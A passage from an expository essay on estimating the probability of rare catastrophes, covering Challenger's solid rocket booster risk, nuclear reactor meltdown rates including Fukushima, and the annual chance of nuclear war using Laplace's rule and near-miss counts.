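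An analyst could add the shuttle's record to Ullian's and treat all solid rockets as one population. That gives 122 failures in about 2,960 rockets, or 1 in 24 per booster, and the shuttle's own flights hardly change the estimate. Using the shuttle alone gives 1 failure in 30 flights, but that estimate is based on a single event.

Statisticians usually look for a compromise between the two. They assume that each rocket programme has its own failure rate, drawn from a common distribution, and use that distribution as the prior for the shuttle. The less the rates vary between programmes, the more weight the prior deserves. If five earlier programmes all failed about 2% of the time, a sixth probably will too, but if their rates ranged from 0.2% to 10%, they would be little help in predicting the sixth, and its own record should count for more. This is a way of choosing K, the weight of the prior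 in the insurance formula that Whitney's committee used in 1918.

Martz and Zimmer (1992) estimated failure rates using data from five military solid rocket programmes and from the shuttle before and after Challenger. They compared ordinary Bayesian analysis with two variants. In empirical Bayes, the analyst fits the distribution of failure rates across programmes to their records, then treats it as known. Bayes empirical Bayes also places a prior on the parameters of that distribution, since five programmes cannot determine them precisely. The methods gave similar estimates but quite different credible intervals. This is to be expected, because data from so few programmes determine the average failure rate much more precisely than how much the rate varies between programmes.

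Their estimate for the Galileo launch was 1 in 60, with a 90% credible interval from 1 in 578 to 1 in 21. The launch succeeded, but a single success is almost no evidence about the risk. NASA flew shuttles until 2011, and no booster failed in the 105 launches from Galileo to the last flight. (NASA lost Columbia in 2003 because debris had damaged its heat shield during the ascent; see Johnson (2012), *Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*.) If the risk had been exactly 1 in 60 each time, the chance of 105 launches without a booster failure would have been 17%.

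That makes the estimate look somewhat high, but the fixed rate leaves out the uncertainty that Martz and Zimmer reported. A gamma distribution with roughly their mean and interval gives a 33% chance of no failure in 105 launches. Updating the distribution on those launches lowers the estimate to about 1 in 140.

NASA had also redesigned the joints after Challenger, so a rate based partly on the old design may not have applied to the new one. Johnson lists sealing problems in the boosters on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger and on only four flights after it, the last in 1996. In *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, a National Academies committee recommended starting from the same historical rate of 1 in 50 and then asking how the shuttle differed. The shuttle's joints resembled those of the Titan III rocket, but their second O-ring suggested a lower risk and the shape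 of their insulation suggested a higher one. The historical rate doesn't show how much to adjust for either difference.

### The O-rings at 31°F

A rate of 1 in 25 is an average over many launches, but Challenger's launch was unusually cold. On the evening before, engineers and managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a three-hour teleconference about a forecast of 31°F. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. According to an account by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), reprinted in Cherry's *Challenger*, the participants looked at a plot of the seven flights with damaged O-rings in the boosters' field joints. The plot showed damage at both low and high temperatures, and they concluded that there was no evidence of a temperature effect in the record. Some engineers still wanted to wait for warmer weather, but Morton Thiokol recommended launching.

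The 16 flights without damage contributed most of the information, but the plot left them out because the people who drew it thought those flights contributed none. All 16 took place at 66°F or above. Of the 23 flights with usable data, all four below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven with damage would have been 0.4%.

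Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used the damage on the 23 flights to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that had not happened on any of them. They fitted a logistic regression, which keeps the estimated probability of damage between 0 and 1 at every temperature. At 31°F they put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more. They estimated that waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. Researchers have also tried using near misses to estimate the risk of nuclear war.

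The National Academies committee published its own version of the calculation as an illustration, and it shows where such a number comes from. A shuttle's boosters had six field joints, each with a primary and a secondary O-ring. For the leak-test pressure used before Challenger's launch, the committee's fitted curve for erosion of a primary ring was

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17 × temperature in °F

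This gives each joint a 33% chance of erosion at 53°F and a 95% chance at 31°F. Gas had blown past 7 of the 24 eroded rings, and in 2 of those 7 cases the secondary ring had eroded as well. Multiplying 0.95 by 7/24 and 2/7 gives each joint a 7.9% chance of all three events at 31°F.

The last step is to estimate the probability that an eroded secondary ring fails. Secondary rings had eroded twice and held both times, so the committee had no failures to count. For no failures in two trials, Laplace's rule gives 1 in 4, which the committee also tried as an example. With that value, the chance that at least one of the six joints fails is 11%. With 1 in 2, it is 22%. The estimate is therefore almost proportional to a quantity for which the only evidence is two near misses.

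The estimate also depends on extending the curve 22 degrees below the coldest previous launch. The committee's 90% interval for the chance of erosion at 31°F ran from 50% to 100%. For the whole mission, assuming a 1 in 4 chance at the last step, its interval was 1% to 12%. The upper end looks too low, since the best-fit values alone give 11%. The similarity between 11% and 13% is weak confirmation because both analyses used the same flights.

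Even so, these estimates would have been precise enough to be useful on the night of the teleconference. A risk of either 5% or 20% was thousands of times the official figure, and NASA could reduce it by waiting for a warmer day.

### NASA's reconstruction

Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA estimated how risky its earlier flights had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) took the latest probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the chances of component failures along each path to an accident, and applied it to the vehicle as it stood at those flights. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) quotes the results as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for one of the last. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays a newspaper account of an earlier version of the analysis, which gave 1 in 9 for each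 of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16.

On these figures, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was also far too low, and the crude failure rate of old boosters was closer than anyone's judgement. *Using Bayesian Estimation to Quantify the Risks of Spaceflight* warns that raw frequencies can overstate a risk after few trials, and gives the period after Challenger as an example. But the raw frequency then was 1 in 25, less than half the risk NASA later calculated.

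The flight record gives little help in deciding which figure is right. The probability of 24 safe flights followed by a loss on the 25th is 0.7% under the newspaper's figures, 0.8% at a constant 1 in 100, and 1.5% at 1 in 25. The case for 1 in 10 therefore rests on engineering knowledge, including what is known about the causes of the Challenger and Columbia losses. Even if all 110 flights after Challenger had been as safe as the last ones, the reconstruction would imply 3.8 losses over the whole programme, and NASA lost two shuttles. NASA may have been lucky. The reconstruction may also overstate the risk, because it is easy to overestimate the chance of a failure that is known to have happened.

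Hamlin found that the risk fell in steps and hardly improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the sizes of these steps. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. The risk rose by about 80% in the late 1990s, after NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank and more debris began to hit the orbiter. Changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%. A beta distribution updated on all 135 flights would not show these changes.

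Benjamin and colleagues also removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. They concluded that the true risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. Assessments remained too favourable afterwards, including one from 1998 that put the risk at 1 in 234. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding blame much of this optimism on leaving out human causes, such as poor testing and mistakes that nobody checked.

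Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin of about four times the calculated risk when a new system is built under time pressure, with unfamiliar technology, and with at least as much priority on cost and schedule as on safety. This would have corrected a careful assessment of the early shuttle fairly well. But it raises the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 20,000, because multiplying works only if the original calculation is roughly right. The formula of Ord and colleagues adds a separate term for the risk if the calculation is worthless. If there is a 1% chance of that, this term alone comes to 1 in 5,000.

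## Core meltdowns in nuclear reactors

The fuel in a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts, and radioactive material may escape. Engineers express the risk of such a core meltdown per reactor-year, or one reactor running for one year. The manufacturer Westinghouse put the risk of serious core damage in its AP1000 reactor at 5.09 in 10 million, or about one accident in two million reactor-years. By the end of 2011 the world's reactors had run for only about 15,000 reactor-years, and researchers counted between 4 and 11 meltdowns in that time.

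Reactor manufacturers have very detailed calculations behind their figures, whereas NASA's managers had none to support their figure of 1 in 100,000 for the shuttle. The gap between the manufacturers' figures and the historical record therefore needs a different explanation.

### From component failures to 5 in 10 million

A probabilistic risk assessment starts with an event that could set off an accident, such as an earthquake or a burst pipe. The analyst draws a tree of what could happen next, with a fork wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. As Lévêque (2013) explains in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, each branch has a conditional probability, the chance of that failure given everything that has already gone wrong. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence, and adding the results for all the paths that end in a meltdown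 gives the total probability of a meltdown.

Suppose that a strong earthquake hits a plant once in 1,000 years, that backup power then fails 1 time in 100, and that a cooling system that needs no electricity then fails 1 time in 20. The yearly probability of a meltdown by this path is

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5 in 10 million

None of the three numbers is extreme, but their product is far too small for anyone to check by waiting.

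The weak point is the 1 in 100 chance that backup power fails. Engineers estimate how often generators fail mostly from tests on ordinary days, but the relevant rate is the one after a strong earthquake. If the earthquake also disabled the backup power half the time, the answer would be 2.5 in 100,000, fifty times higher. Multiplying ordinary failure rates is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely.

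Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, recounts that in 1966 General Electric estimated the risk for its reactors at 1 in a million a year by assuming that three subsystems would each fail independently once in 100 years. If even one in ten of a subsystem's failures had a cause that also disabled the other two, the risk would be 1 in 1,000 a year.

### Thirteen generators and one wave

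The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju supposes that each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures were independent, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be 13 × 0.1^12 × 0.9, or about 1 in 85 billion. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of the generators, and three reactors melted down.

Lévêque cites the risk analyst Woody Epstein, who estimated the chance of a strong earthquake followed by a wave of over eight metres at 8.1 in 10,000 a year. Given the layout of the plant, such a wave would almost certainly destroy the generators, so the probability of losing them was roughly that of the wave. This probability is about 70 million times the one calculated by assuming that the generators fail independently, and adding more generators in the same place would hardly have reduced it.

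An analyst can account for a shared cause by giving it its own branch, but first has to think of the cause and then assign it a realistic probability. Japanese modellers had put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 8 near the Fukushima plant at less than 2 in 100,000 a year. According to Lévêque, historians have found six on that coast since the year 869, or about 5 in 1,000 a year, which is 250 times the modelled figure. Safety assessments also generally assumed that a plant would regain power within 24 hours, but Fukushima was without it for 11 days. Bizet and Lévêque (2016) add in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents* that these assessments assume perfect compliance with safety rules.

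### Official estimates as priors

Engineers' calculations of meltdown risk draw on decades of knowledge that an estimate based only on accident counts would leave out. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) uses these calculations as priors. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first American assessment, which put the risk of a meltdown at 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, with an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. A second study in 1990 gave an average of 8.9 in 100,000 for five American plants.

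Escobar Rangel and Lévêque expressed each study as one accident in a certain number of reactor-years. The upper bound from 1975 became Gamma(1, 3,500), and the average from 1990 became Gamma(1, 10,000). Their record had ten meltdowns from 1959 to 2011, with Fukushima as one of them, in about 15,000 reactor-years. Updating the two priors on this record gives:

Gamma(1, 3,500) becomes Gamma(11, 18,500), with a mean of about 6.0 in 10,000

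Gamma(1, 10,000) becomes Gamma(11, 25,000), with a mean of about 4.4 in 10,000

The priors differ by a factor of almost three, but the posteriors differ by about a third. Representing the 1975 study by its upper bound is a little odd. The study's central estimate would give Gamma(1, 20,000) and a posterior mean of 3.1 in 10,000, which is lower but still six times that estimate.

The record outweighs these priors only because they are fairly weak. Treating Westinghouse's figure the same way would give a prior of roughly Gamma(1, 2,000,000), and ten meltdowns would raise its mean only to about 1 in 180,000. The shuttle managers' overconfident prior had the same problem.

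### How much Fukushima changed the estimate

With either official prior, adding the Fukushima accident raises the estimated rate by only 7 or 8%. The prior counts as one accident and the earlier record contains nine, so Fukushima raises the total from ten to eleven, an increase of 10%. The additional reactor-years from 2011 offset part of that increase.

But the formula assumes that the rate has been the same since the 1950s. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque therefore tried two other models, in which the rate can change. Their results are below, in meltdowns per 10,000 reactor-years.

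| Model | Estimate for 2010 | Estimate for 2011 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, no prior | 6.2 | 6.7 | 1.08 |
| Constant rate, 1990 prior | 4.1 | 4.4 | 1.08 |
| Falling trend | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Recent years count more | 0.44 | 19.5 | 44 |

In the falling-trend model, the meltdown rate shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. The best fit is 11% a year, which halves the rate every six years. By 2010 the estimated rate was so low that a new meltdown more than tripled it.

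The last model gives older data less weight. Every year the analyst multiplies the accumulated accidents and reactor-years by a factor ω, then adds those of the new year. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated ω at 0.814. An accident therefore keeps 13% of its weight after ten years, and by 2011 the Chernobyl accident of 1986 had less than 1% of its original weight.

The paper's abstract says the rate increases by a factor of ten under this model, but its results table implies a factor of 44. Working through the rule by hand supports the smaller figure. With 433 reactors, the discounted exposure settles at 433 / (1 − 0.814), or about 2,330 reactor-years. At that exposure, the estimate for 2010 corresponds to 0.10 accidents. Discounting this number and adding Fukushima gives 1.08. Dividing by 2,330 gives 4.7 in 10,000 per reactor-year, about ten times the estimate for 2010. The rate in the table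 would mean 0.85 meltdowns a year worldwide, which is very hard to believe.

The same accident raises the estimate by 8%, triples it, or multiplies it by ten, depending on how the analyst thinks the risk changes over time. This choice of likelihood matters much more than the choice between the two official priors.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque tested the hypothesis that ω = 1, under which old and recent accidents are equally informative, and firmly rejected it. In the journal version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2014), they report that independence fails once the definition of an accident includes less serious events. They conclude that past accidents influence the present risk, through lessons that take years to spread across a fleet of long-lived reactors. But the test would also reject ω = 1 if the accident rate had fallen without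 any accident affecting another.

The rate seems to have fallen, but probably less than the trend model implies. Five of the ten meltdowns happened before 1970, by which time commercial reactors had run for only about 400 reactor-years by Raju's estimate. Three of those five were in experimental or demonstration reactors, so part of the fall comes from a change in the kind of reactor in use.

Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, looked for a trend in lesser accidents, which are more common. In a list of 99 accidents, the rate fell by a factor of 2.5, from 1 in 100 reactor-years in 1963 to 1 in 250 in 2010. An 11% yearly fall over the same period would have reduced it by a factor of more than 200. A preliminary plot of a shorter list of 16 accidents showed no clear improvement after the first 500 reactor-years. Both lists depend on which accidents became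 public. The United States had 54 accidents on the longer list, against about 15 expected from the rate elsewhere, and Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American reactors were less safe or American reporting was better.

### Testing the manufacturers' figures

In a paper revised in 2016, Raju asked how probable it was that the rate of core-damage accidents was as low as reactor manufacturers calculated, rather than trying to find the true rate. He counted 8 such accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or one per 1,906 reactor-years.

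His prior was flat, or uniform, up to some high limit. In gamma terms this is Gamma(1, 0), and the record turns it into Gamma(9, 15,247), with a mean of 5.9 in 10,000. For a rate r far below that mean, the posterior probability that the true rate is r or less is approximately

(15,247 × r)^9 / 9!

For Westinghouse's figure of 5.09 in 10 million, this comes to 3 × 10^−25. Counting the three Fukushima meltdowns as one accident raises it to 3 × 10^−19.

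A flat prior gives little probability to small rates. Even with an upper limit of 1 in 100, it gives only a 1 in 20,000 chance to rates as low as Westinghouse's. This objection is minor, because eight accidents are about 4 × 10^20 times more probable at a rate of 1 in 1,906 than at Westinghouse's figure, and this likelihood ratio does not depend on the prior.

Raju also tested whether improvements in safety could make the figures plausible. He first let the rate fall exponentially as the industry gained experience, by up to a factor of 50. The probability for Westinghouse's figure rose to 10^−17, still negligible. He then assumed that French reactors were twice as safe as others, and again found the figure for large releases from the French-designed EPR practically impossible.

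These tests are less decisive than they look. Westinghouse's figure is about 1,000 times lower than the observed rate, so a model that allows at most a 50-fold improvement almost rules it out before any data are considered. Neither the AP1000 nor the EPR was running by the end of 2012, and a record with no AP1000s cannot make a claim about them improbable to 25 decimal places. Raju warns against taking the exact values seriously, but the evidence does not support his conclusion that the record has "conclusively falsified" the industry's claims.

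A fairer test compares old reactors with the risks that analysts calculated for them. At the 1975 study's estimate of 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents in 15,247 reactor-years is 0.76. The chance of eight or more is about 1 in 700,000, and the chance of six or more, which is the count if Fukushima is treated as one accident, is about 1 in 7,000. The study's upper bound of 3 in 10,000 fits the record much better, with a 9% chance of eight or more.

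The 1975 study also covered only American reactors. Rose and Sweeting count 3,731 reactor-years of American operation by the end of 2011, with one meltdown in a commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979. At the study's rate of 5 meltdowns per 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one meltdown over that period was 17%. The American record alone therefore does not refute the study. The case against it depends on applying its figure to Soviet, French and Japanese plants.

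Lévêque considers whether uncertainty in the calculated risks could explain the observed rate of one accident in 1,300 reactor-years. For two reactors at Surry in Virginia, experts gave a 90% interval of 6.8 in a million to 1.3 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The upper end is one accident in about 7,700 reactor-years, so the observed rate is well above the interval. Lévêque mistakenly converts it to one in 769, which would put the observed rate inside the interval.

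### Which meltdowns count

The number of accidents depends on the definition. Lévêque includes early experimental plants that supplied electricity to the grid. Raju leaves out experimental reactors but keeps two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. Rose and Sweeting leave out all three. In the 1980 accident at Saint-Laurent, the fuel in one channel melted and nothing escaped from the site. Nuclear Engineering International lists it at level 4 on the seven-level international scale, below Three Mile Island at level 5 and Chernobyl and Fukushima at level 7. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, has the shortest list. Its *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* names Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as the only significant accidents at nuclear power plants.

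| Count | Fukushima counted as | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lévêque | three | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | one | 10 | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| Raju | three | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 |
| Raju, alternative count | one | 6 | 15,247 | 2,500 |
| Rose and Sweeting | one | 4 | 14,766 | 3,700 |
| World Nuclear Association | one | 3 | over 20,000 | 6,700 |

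Narrowing the definition puts the focus on the disasters people fear, rather than accidents that harmed nobody outside the plant, but it leaves very few events to count. With four accidents, Rose and Sweeting's 95% confidence interval runs from one in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548. The choice of definition changes the estimate by a factor of about five, more than the choice between the two official priors does. Changing the definition does not make the manufacturers' figures accurate for past reactors, since even three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is about 300 times the rate calculated for the AP1000.

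Rose and Sweeting count Fukushima once because a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Raju prefers to count it three times because each reactor contributed its own operating years to the total. Raju's count is right for estimating the average risk to a single reactor. But the three meltdowns were not independent, so they provide little more evidence about the rate than one would, and an interval that treats all eight accidents on Raju's list as independent is too narrow. Anyone estimating the chance of another accident somewhere in the world should count Fukushima as one event, which gives six events on Raju's list.

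### Old reactors and new designs

The industry's main reply is that the record comes from reactors that nobody would build today. The World Nuclear Association puts the calculated risk of core damage at about one in a million a year for the best plants now running, and almost one in 10 million for those likely to be built in the next decade. It cites a 2010 report by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, in which the calculated frequency of a large radioactive release falls by a factor of 1,600 from the earliest designs to the newest. Some new reactors can also cool themselves by gravity and convection, without electricity. The association argues that such a design "would have averted the Fukushima accident", where the loss of power stopped the cooling.

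This is a good argument about Fukushima, since a cooling system that needs no electricity does not depend on generators that a wave can flood. It gives weaker support to the figure of 5 in 10 million, because the factor of 1,600 comes from the same kind of calculation that the critics distrust. As with the shuttle, a small doubt about the calculation can greatly raise the estimated risk. A 1% chance that an AP1000 is no safer than the average reactor in Raju's record adds about 5 in a million to the risk, which is ten times Westinghouse's figure.

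Experience with the new designs could refute the figure of 5.09 in 10 million per reactor-year, but could not confirm it in any useful time. Under the Rule of Three, the upper limit would fall to that figure only after about six million reactor-years without an accident, which would take a fleet of 400 reactors nearly 15,000 years.

Operating experience can quickly refute a risk estimate. Raju mentions Boeing's 787 airliner. Boeing calculated that a battery would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

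Raju also points to the manufacturers' reluctance to accept liability for accidents in India. Indian officials quoted a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. At that risk, insuring a reactor up to the legal cap of 25 billion rupees should cost about 2,500 rupees a year. Raju infers that the industry does not believe its own figures. He may be right, but he acknowledges that a company could also fear that a future government would ignore the cap.

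Lévêque defends the assessments on other grounds, arguing that their main purpose is to find a plant's weakest points and that the total risk estimate is a by-product. The 1975 study drew attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes several years before the Three Mile Island accident made both urgent. An assessment can be useful in this way even when its total is wrong by a factor of ten.

The reply applies to only a small part of today's risk. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025*, most nuclear electricity comes from reactors that have been in service for 30 to 50 years.

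### The record up to 2026

In January 2026 the reactor database of the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, listed 20,551 reactor-years of operation and 415 reactors running. No power reactor has melted down since Fukushima in 2011. Updating the 1990 prior on ten meltdowns in 20,551 reactor-years gives Gamma(11, 30,551), with a mean of 3.6 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The years since 2011 have lowered the constant-rate estimate by about a fifth, from 4.4 in 10,000.

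In the discounting model, the estimate falls by 19% in every year without an accident. Fourteen such years reduce the hand-calculated estimate of 4.7 in 10,000 to less than 0.3 in 10,000. This is a serious defect in the model, because the estimate would fall by the same amount whether or not anyone had made a reactor safer. The model had produced a similarly low estimate just before Fukushima.

Two months after the Fukushima accident, a French newspaper article put the risk of a reactor accident in Europe over the next 30 years at more than 100%. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque trace this figure to multiplying four destroyed reactors in 14,000 reactor-years by 143 reactors and 30 years. The result, 1.2, is the expected number of accidents, which the article treated as a probability. The probability of at least one accident is about 70%.

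If 415 reactors run for the next ten years, they will add 4,150 reactor-years. The updated constant-rate model gives a 75% chance of at least one more meltdown in that time. With Rose and Sweeting's count of four and a flat prior, the chance is 60%. The discounting model gives about 10% if the rate stays where it is now, and extending the falling trend from 2011 gives 1.5%.

Events since 2010 roughly test the two extremes. From the data up to 2010, the constant-rate model gave a 16% chance of a meltdown in 2011 and the falling trend gave 0.4%, a likelihood ratio of 38 in favour of the constant rate. For the next 14 years without a meltdown, the constant rate gave 11% and the trend gave 92%, a ratio of about 8 in favour of the trend. Together, the two periods favour the constant rate by between 4 and 5 to 1. This somewhat overstates the case for a constant rate, because it treats the fitted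 trend as exact, and the record before 2010 strongly favours some decline. A slower decline, closer to the one Rose and Sweeting found in lesser accidents, would fit both periods better and would put the chance of another meltdown within ten years much nearer to 60% than to 1.5%.

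## Nuclear war since 1945

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. If each of the 81 years to August 2026 counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a chance of nuclear use in the next year of 1 / (81 + 2), or 1.2%.

This record starts just after the only two nuclear attacks. Counting 1945 as a year with an event would give 2 / 84, or 2.4%, but there is a good case for leaving it out. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) point out in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that when an analyst starts the record at an event, it is certain to contain one, so that event is no evidence of how often others will follow. Conditions have also changed. Japan did not know that the bomb existed, as Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) note in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, so the United States could not have forced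 a surrender by threatening to use it.

The starting date has less effect on the estimate. In the book chapter *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955. Counting from then gives 71 years without nuclear war and raises the estimate only to 1.4%.

### Decades, years and days

Counting in years was arbitrary, and it changes the answer when the record is short. Sevilla and Erdil give the example of architects in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years, who want to know the chance of one in the next ten. The same numbers apply to someone in August 1955 asking about the chance of nuclear use in the next decade.

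If the whole decade is one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 3 chance of an event in the next decade. If the decade is ten trials, each further quiet year lowers the estimate a little, and the chance of ten more quiet years is

11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21

That makes the chance of an event 10/21, or 48%. Counting days brings it to almost exactly 50%.

| Length of a trial | Prior chance of a quiet first decade | Chance of an event in the second decade |
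|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 1 in 2 | 33% |
| One year | 1 in 11 | 48% |
| One day | 1 in 3,653 | 50% |

The estimates differ because they use different priors. A uniform prior on the chance of nuclear war per decade implies a 50% chance of a decade without one, while a uniform prior on the chance per day makes such a decade almost impossible.

Sevilla and Erdil remove the arbitrary choice by making the trials shorter and shorter, an idea they credit to Eric Neyman. Cut a quiet period of T years into N equal parts. The next t years then contain Nt/T parts of the same length. The fractions cancel as before, so the chance of no event in the next t years is

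(N + 1) / (N + Nt/T + 1)

Dividing the top and bottom by N, and letting N grow without limit, leaves

1 / (1 + t/T) = T / (T + t)

For nuclear weapons, T is 81. The chance of no use in the coming decade is 81/91, so the chance of at least one use is 11%. There is an even chance of nuclear use within the next 81 years.

Raju's flat prior for reactors, Gamma(1, 0), gives the same result. Sevilla and Erdil would have preferred Gamma(0, 0), which contains no imaginary event and has the same form in any unit of time. But if no events have been recorded, that prior puts the chance of any future event at zero, so they added one imaginary event.

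With an 81-year record, the choice of time unit hardly affects the estimate. Treating each year as a trial gives a 10.9% probability of nuclear war in the coming decade, while treating the record as eight decades without nuclear war gives 10%. The choice of unit is a serious problem only when the forecast covers a period about as long as the record, or longer.

### A 50% chance in the first year

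A worse fault of Laplace's rule is that it starts from a 50% chance of an event in the first trial. With yearly trials, someone applying it in August 1945 would have put the chance of another nuclear attack within a year at 50%, and the chance of going 81 years without one, as has happened, at only 1 in 82.

Tom Davidson, who needed a starting point for estimating when general AI might arrive, proposed choosing the first-trial chance from similar past cases. The prior still contains one imaginary event, but the analyst adds M imaginary quiet years. After N real quiet years, the chance of an event in the next year is

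1 / (N + M + 2)

Before any record exists, N is 0 and the chance is 1 / (M + 2). A first-year chance of 1% therefore requires M = 98, which gives the Beta(1, 99) prior from the airliner example. After 81 years without nuclear war, the estimate falls to 1/181, or 0.55%. This prior also largely solves the unit problem, because an analyst who counts in months would start from about 1 in 1,200 for the first month and get the same 0.55% for the next year.

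| First-year chance | M | Prior chance of 81 quiet years | Next year | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 8 | 10% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 98 | 55% | 0.55% | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 998 | 93% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

The record of 81 years without nuclear war is 45 times more probable under the prior that starts at 1% than under Laplace's, which is a strong reason to prefer the lower start. But it is only 1.7 times more probable under a prior that starts at 0.1% than under the one that starts at 1%, so it is too little evidence to tell whether next year's risk is about 1 in 200 or 1 in 1,000. Both comparisons ignore the possibility that a large enough nuclear war would have left nobody to count the years.

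The first-year chance has to come from another source. An obvious reference class is wars between the most powerful countries, but people who believe in deterrence think nuclear weapons made such wars much rarer. Choosing the reference class therefore means taking a side on whether deterrence works.

### Counting near misses

Hellman compares each year without nuclear war to a coin that landed on tails. Sixty-six tails in a row are weak evidence about the chance of a rare head, but some of the coins may have teetered on their edges first, and these near misses provide further evidence. He illustrates this with the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. Its tyres had failed at ten to a hundred times the rate on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. In the crash, a burst tyre pierced a tank and the leaking fuel caught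 fire. An analyst could have recognised the danger before anyone died by using leaks on other aircraft to estimate the chance of a fire.

Hellman had tried the same approach on nuclear war in 2008. He explains the model in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012), a course handout. It covers only crises over Cuba. He found three events in 50 years that could have set one off: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. That is 6% a year. One of the three led to a crisis, in October 1962, so he multiplied by a third. He then put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50%:

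0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.2% to 1% a year

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models a different path, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches missiles in response. In the American warning system, operators investigate when one sensor picks up a possible missile. If a second kind of sensor seems to confirm it, commanders hold a conference to assess the threat. If they are confident that the attack is real, they brief the president, who may have only minutes to decide.

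Between 1977 and 1983, the US warning system produced 43 to 255 lowest-level alarms a year, and either none or two a year that led to a threat conference. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the Russian system behaves similarly. They included crises in their model, at a most likely rate of 2% a year, because leaders may act on weaker evidence when they already expect an attack. They then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing the uncertain quantities at random each time.

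The estimated chance of an inadvertent war had a mean of 2% a year and a median of 0.9%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. Under the assumption that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the mean fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%. The mean is far above the median because a small part of the distribution lies at very high rates.

As a check, Barrett and colleagues noted that 37 years without such a war rule out only rates above 8% a year, at the 95% level. This is the Rule of Three again, and almost any believable model would pass this check.

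### Why more false alarms need not mean more risk

When Barrett and colleagues reduced the number of false alarms, the estimated risk did not fall in proportion, because with fewer alarms on record the model assigned each one a higher chance of reaching the president.

The cause is the prior. No American alarm is known to have gone that far, so they estimated the chance from a uniform prior and a zero-event record. Suppose that r alarms a year have occurred for T years and none has led to disaster. Laplace's rule gives each alarm a chance of 1 / (rT + 2). Multiplying by r alarms a year gives

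r / (rT + 2), which is close to 1/T when there are many alarms

The estimate is 2.7% a year whether there were ten or a hundred alarms a year over the 37 years. Laplace's rule applied directly to the 37 years gives 2.6%, so counting alarms barely changes the estimate.

A longer list of incidents also gives the same estimate as counting years. *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 ways a nuclear war could start and lists 60 historical incidents. One is the Second World War, which leaves 59 that did not lead to nuclear war in about 73 years. Laplace's rule gives each incident a 1 in 61 chance of leading to nuclear war, and at 59/73 incidents a year, the annual probability is 1.3%. Applying the rule to the years instead also gives 1.3%.

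A list of near misses therefore improves the estimate only if there is separate evidence of how close each one came to war. For this reason, Baum and colleagues decline to give a probability. They cite one study arguing that many of the incidents came quite close to war and another arguing that none since 1945 has come close.

### From a crisis to a war

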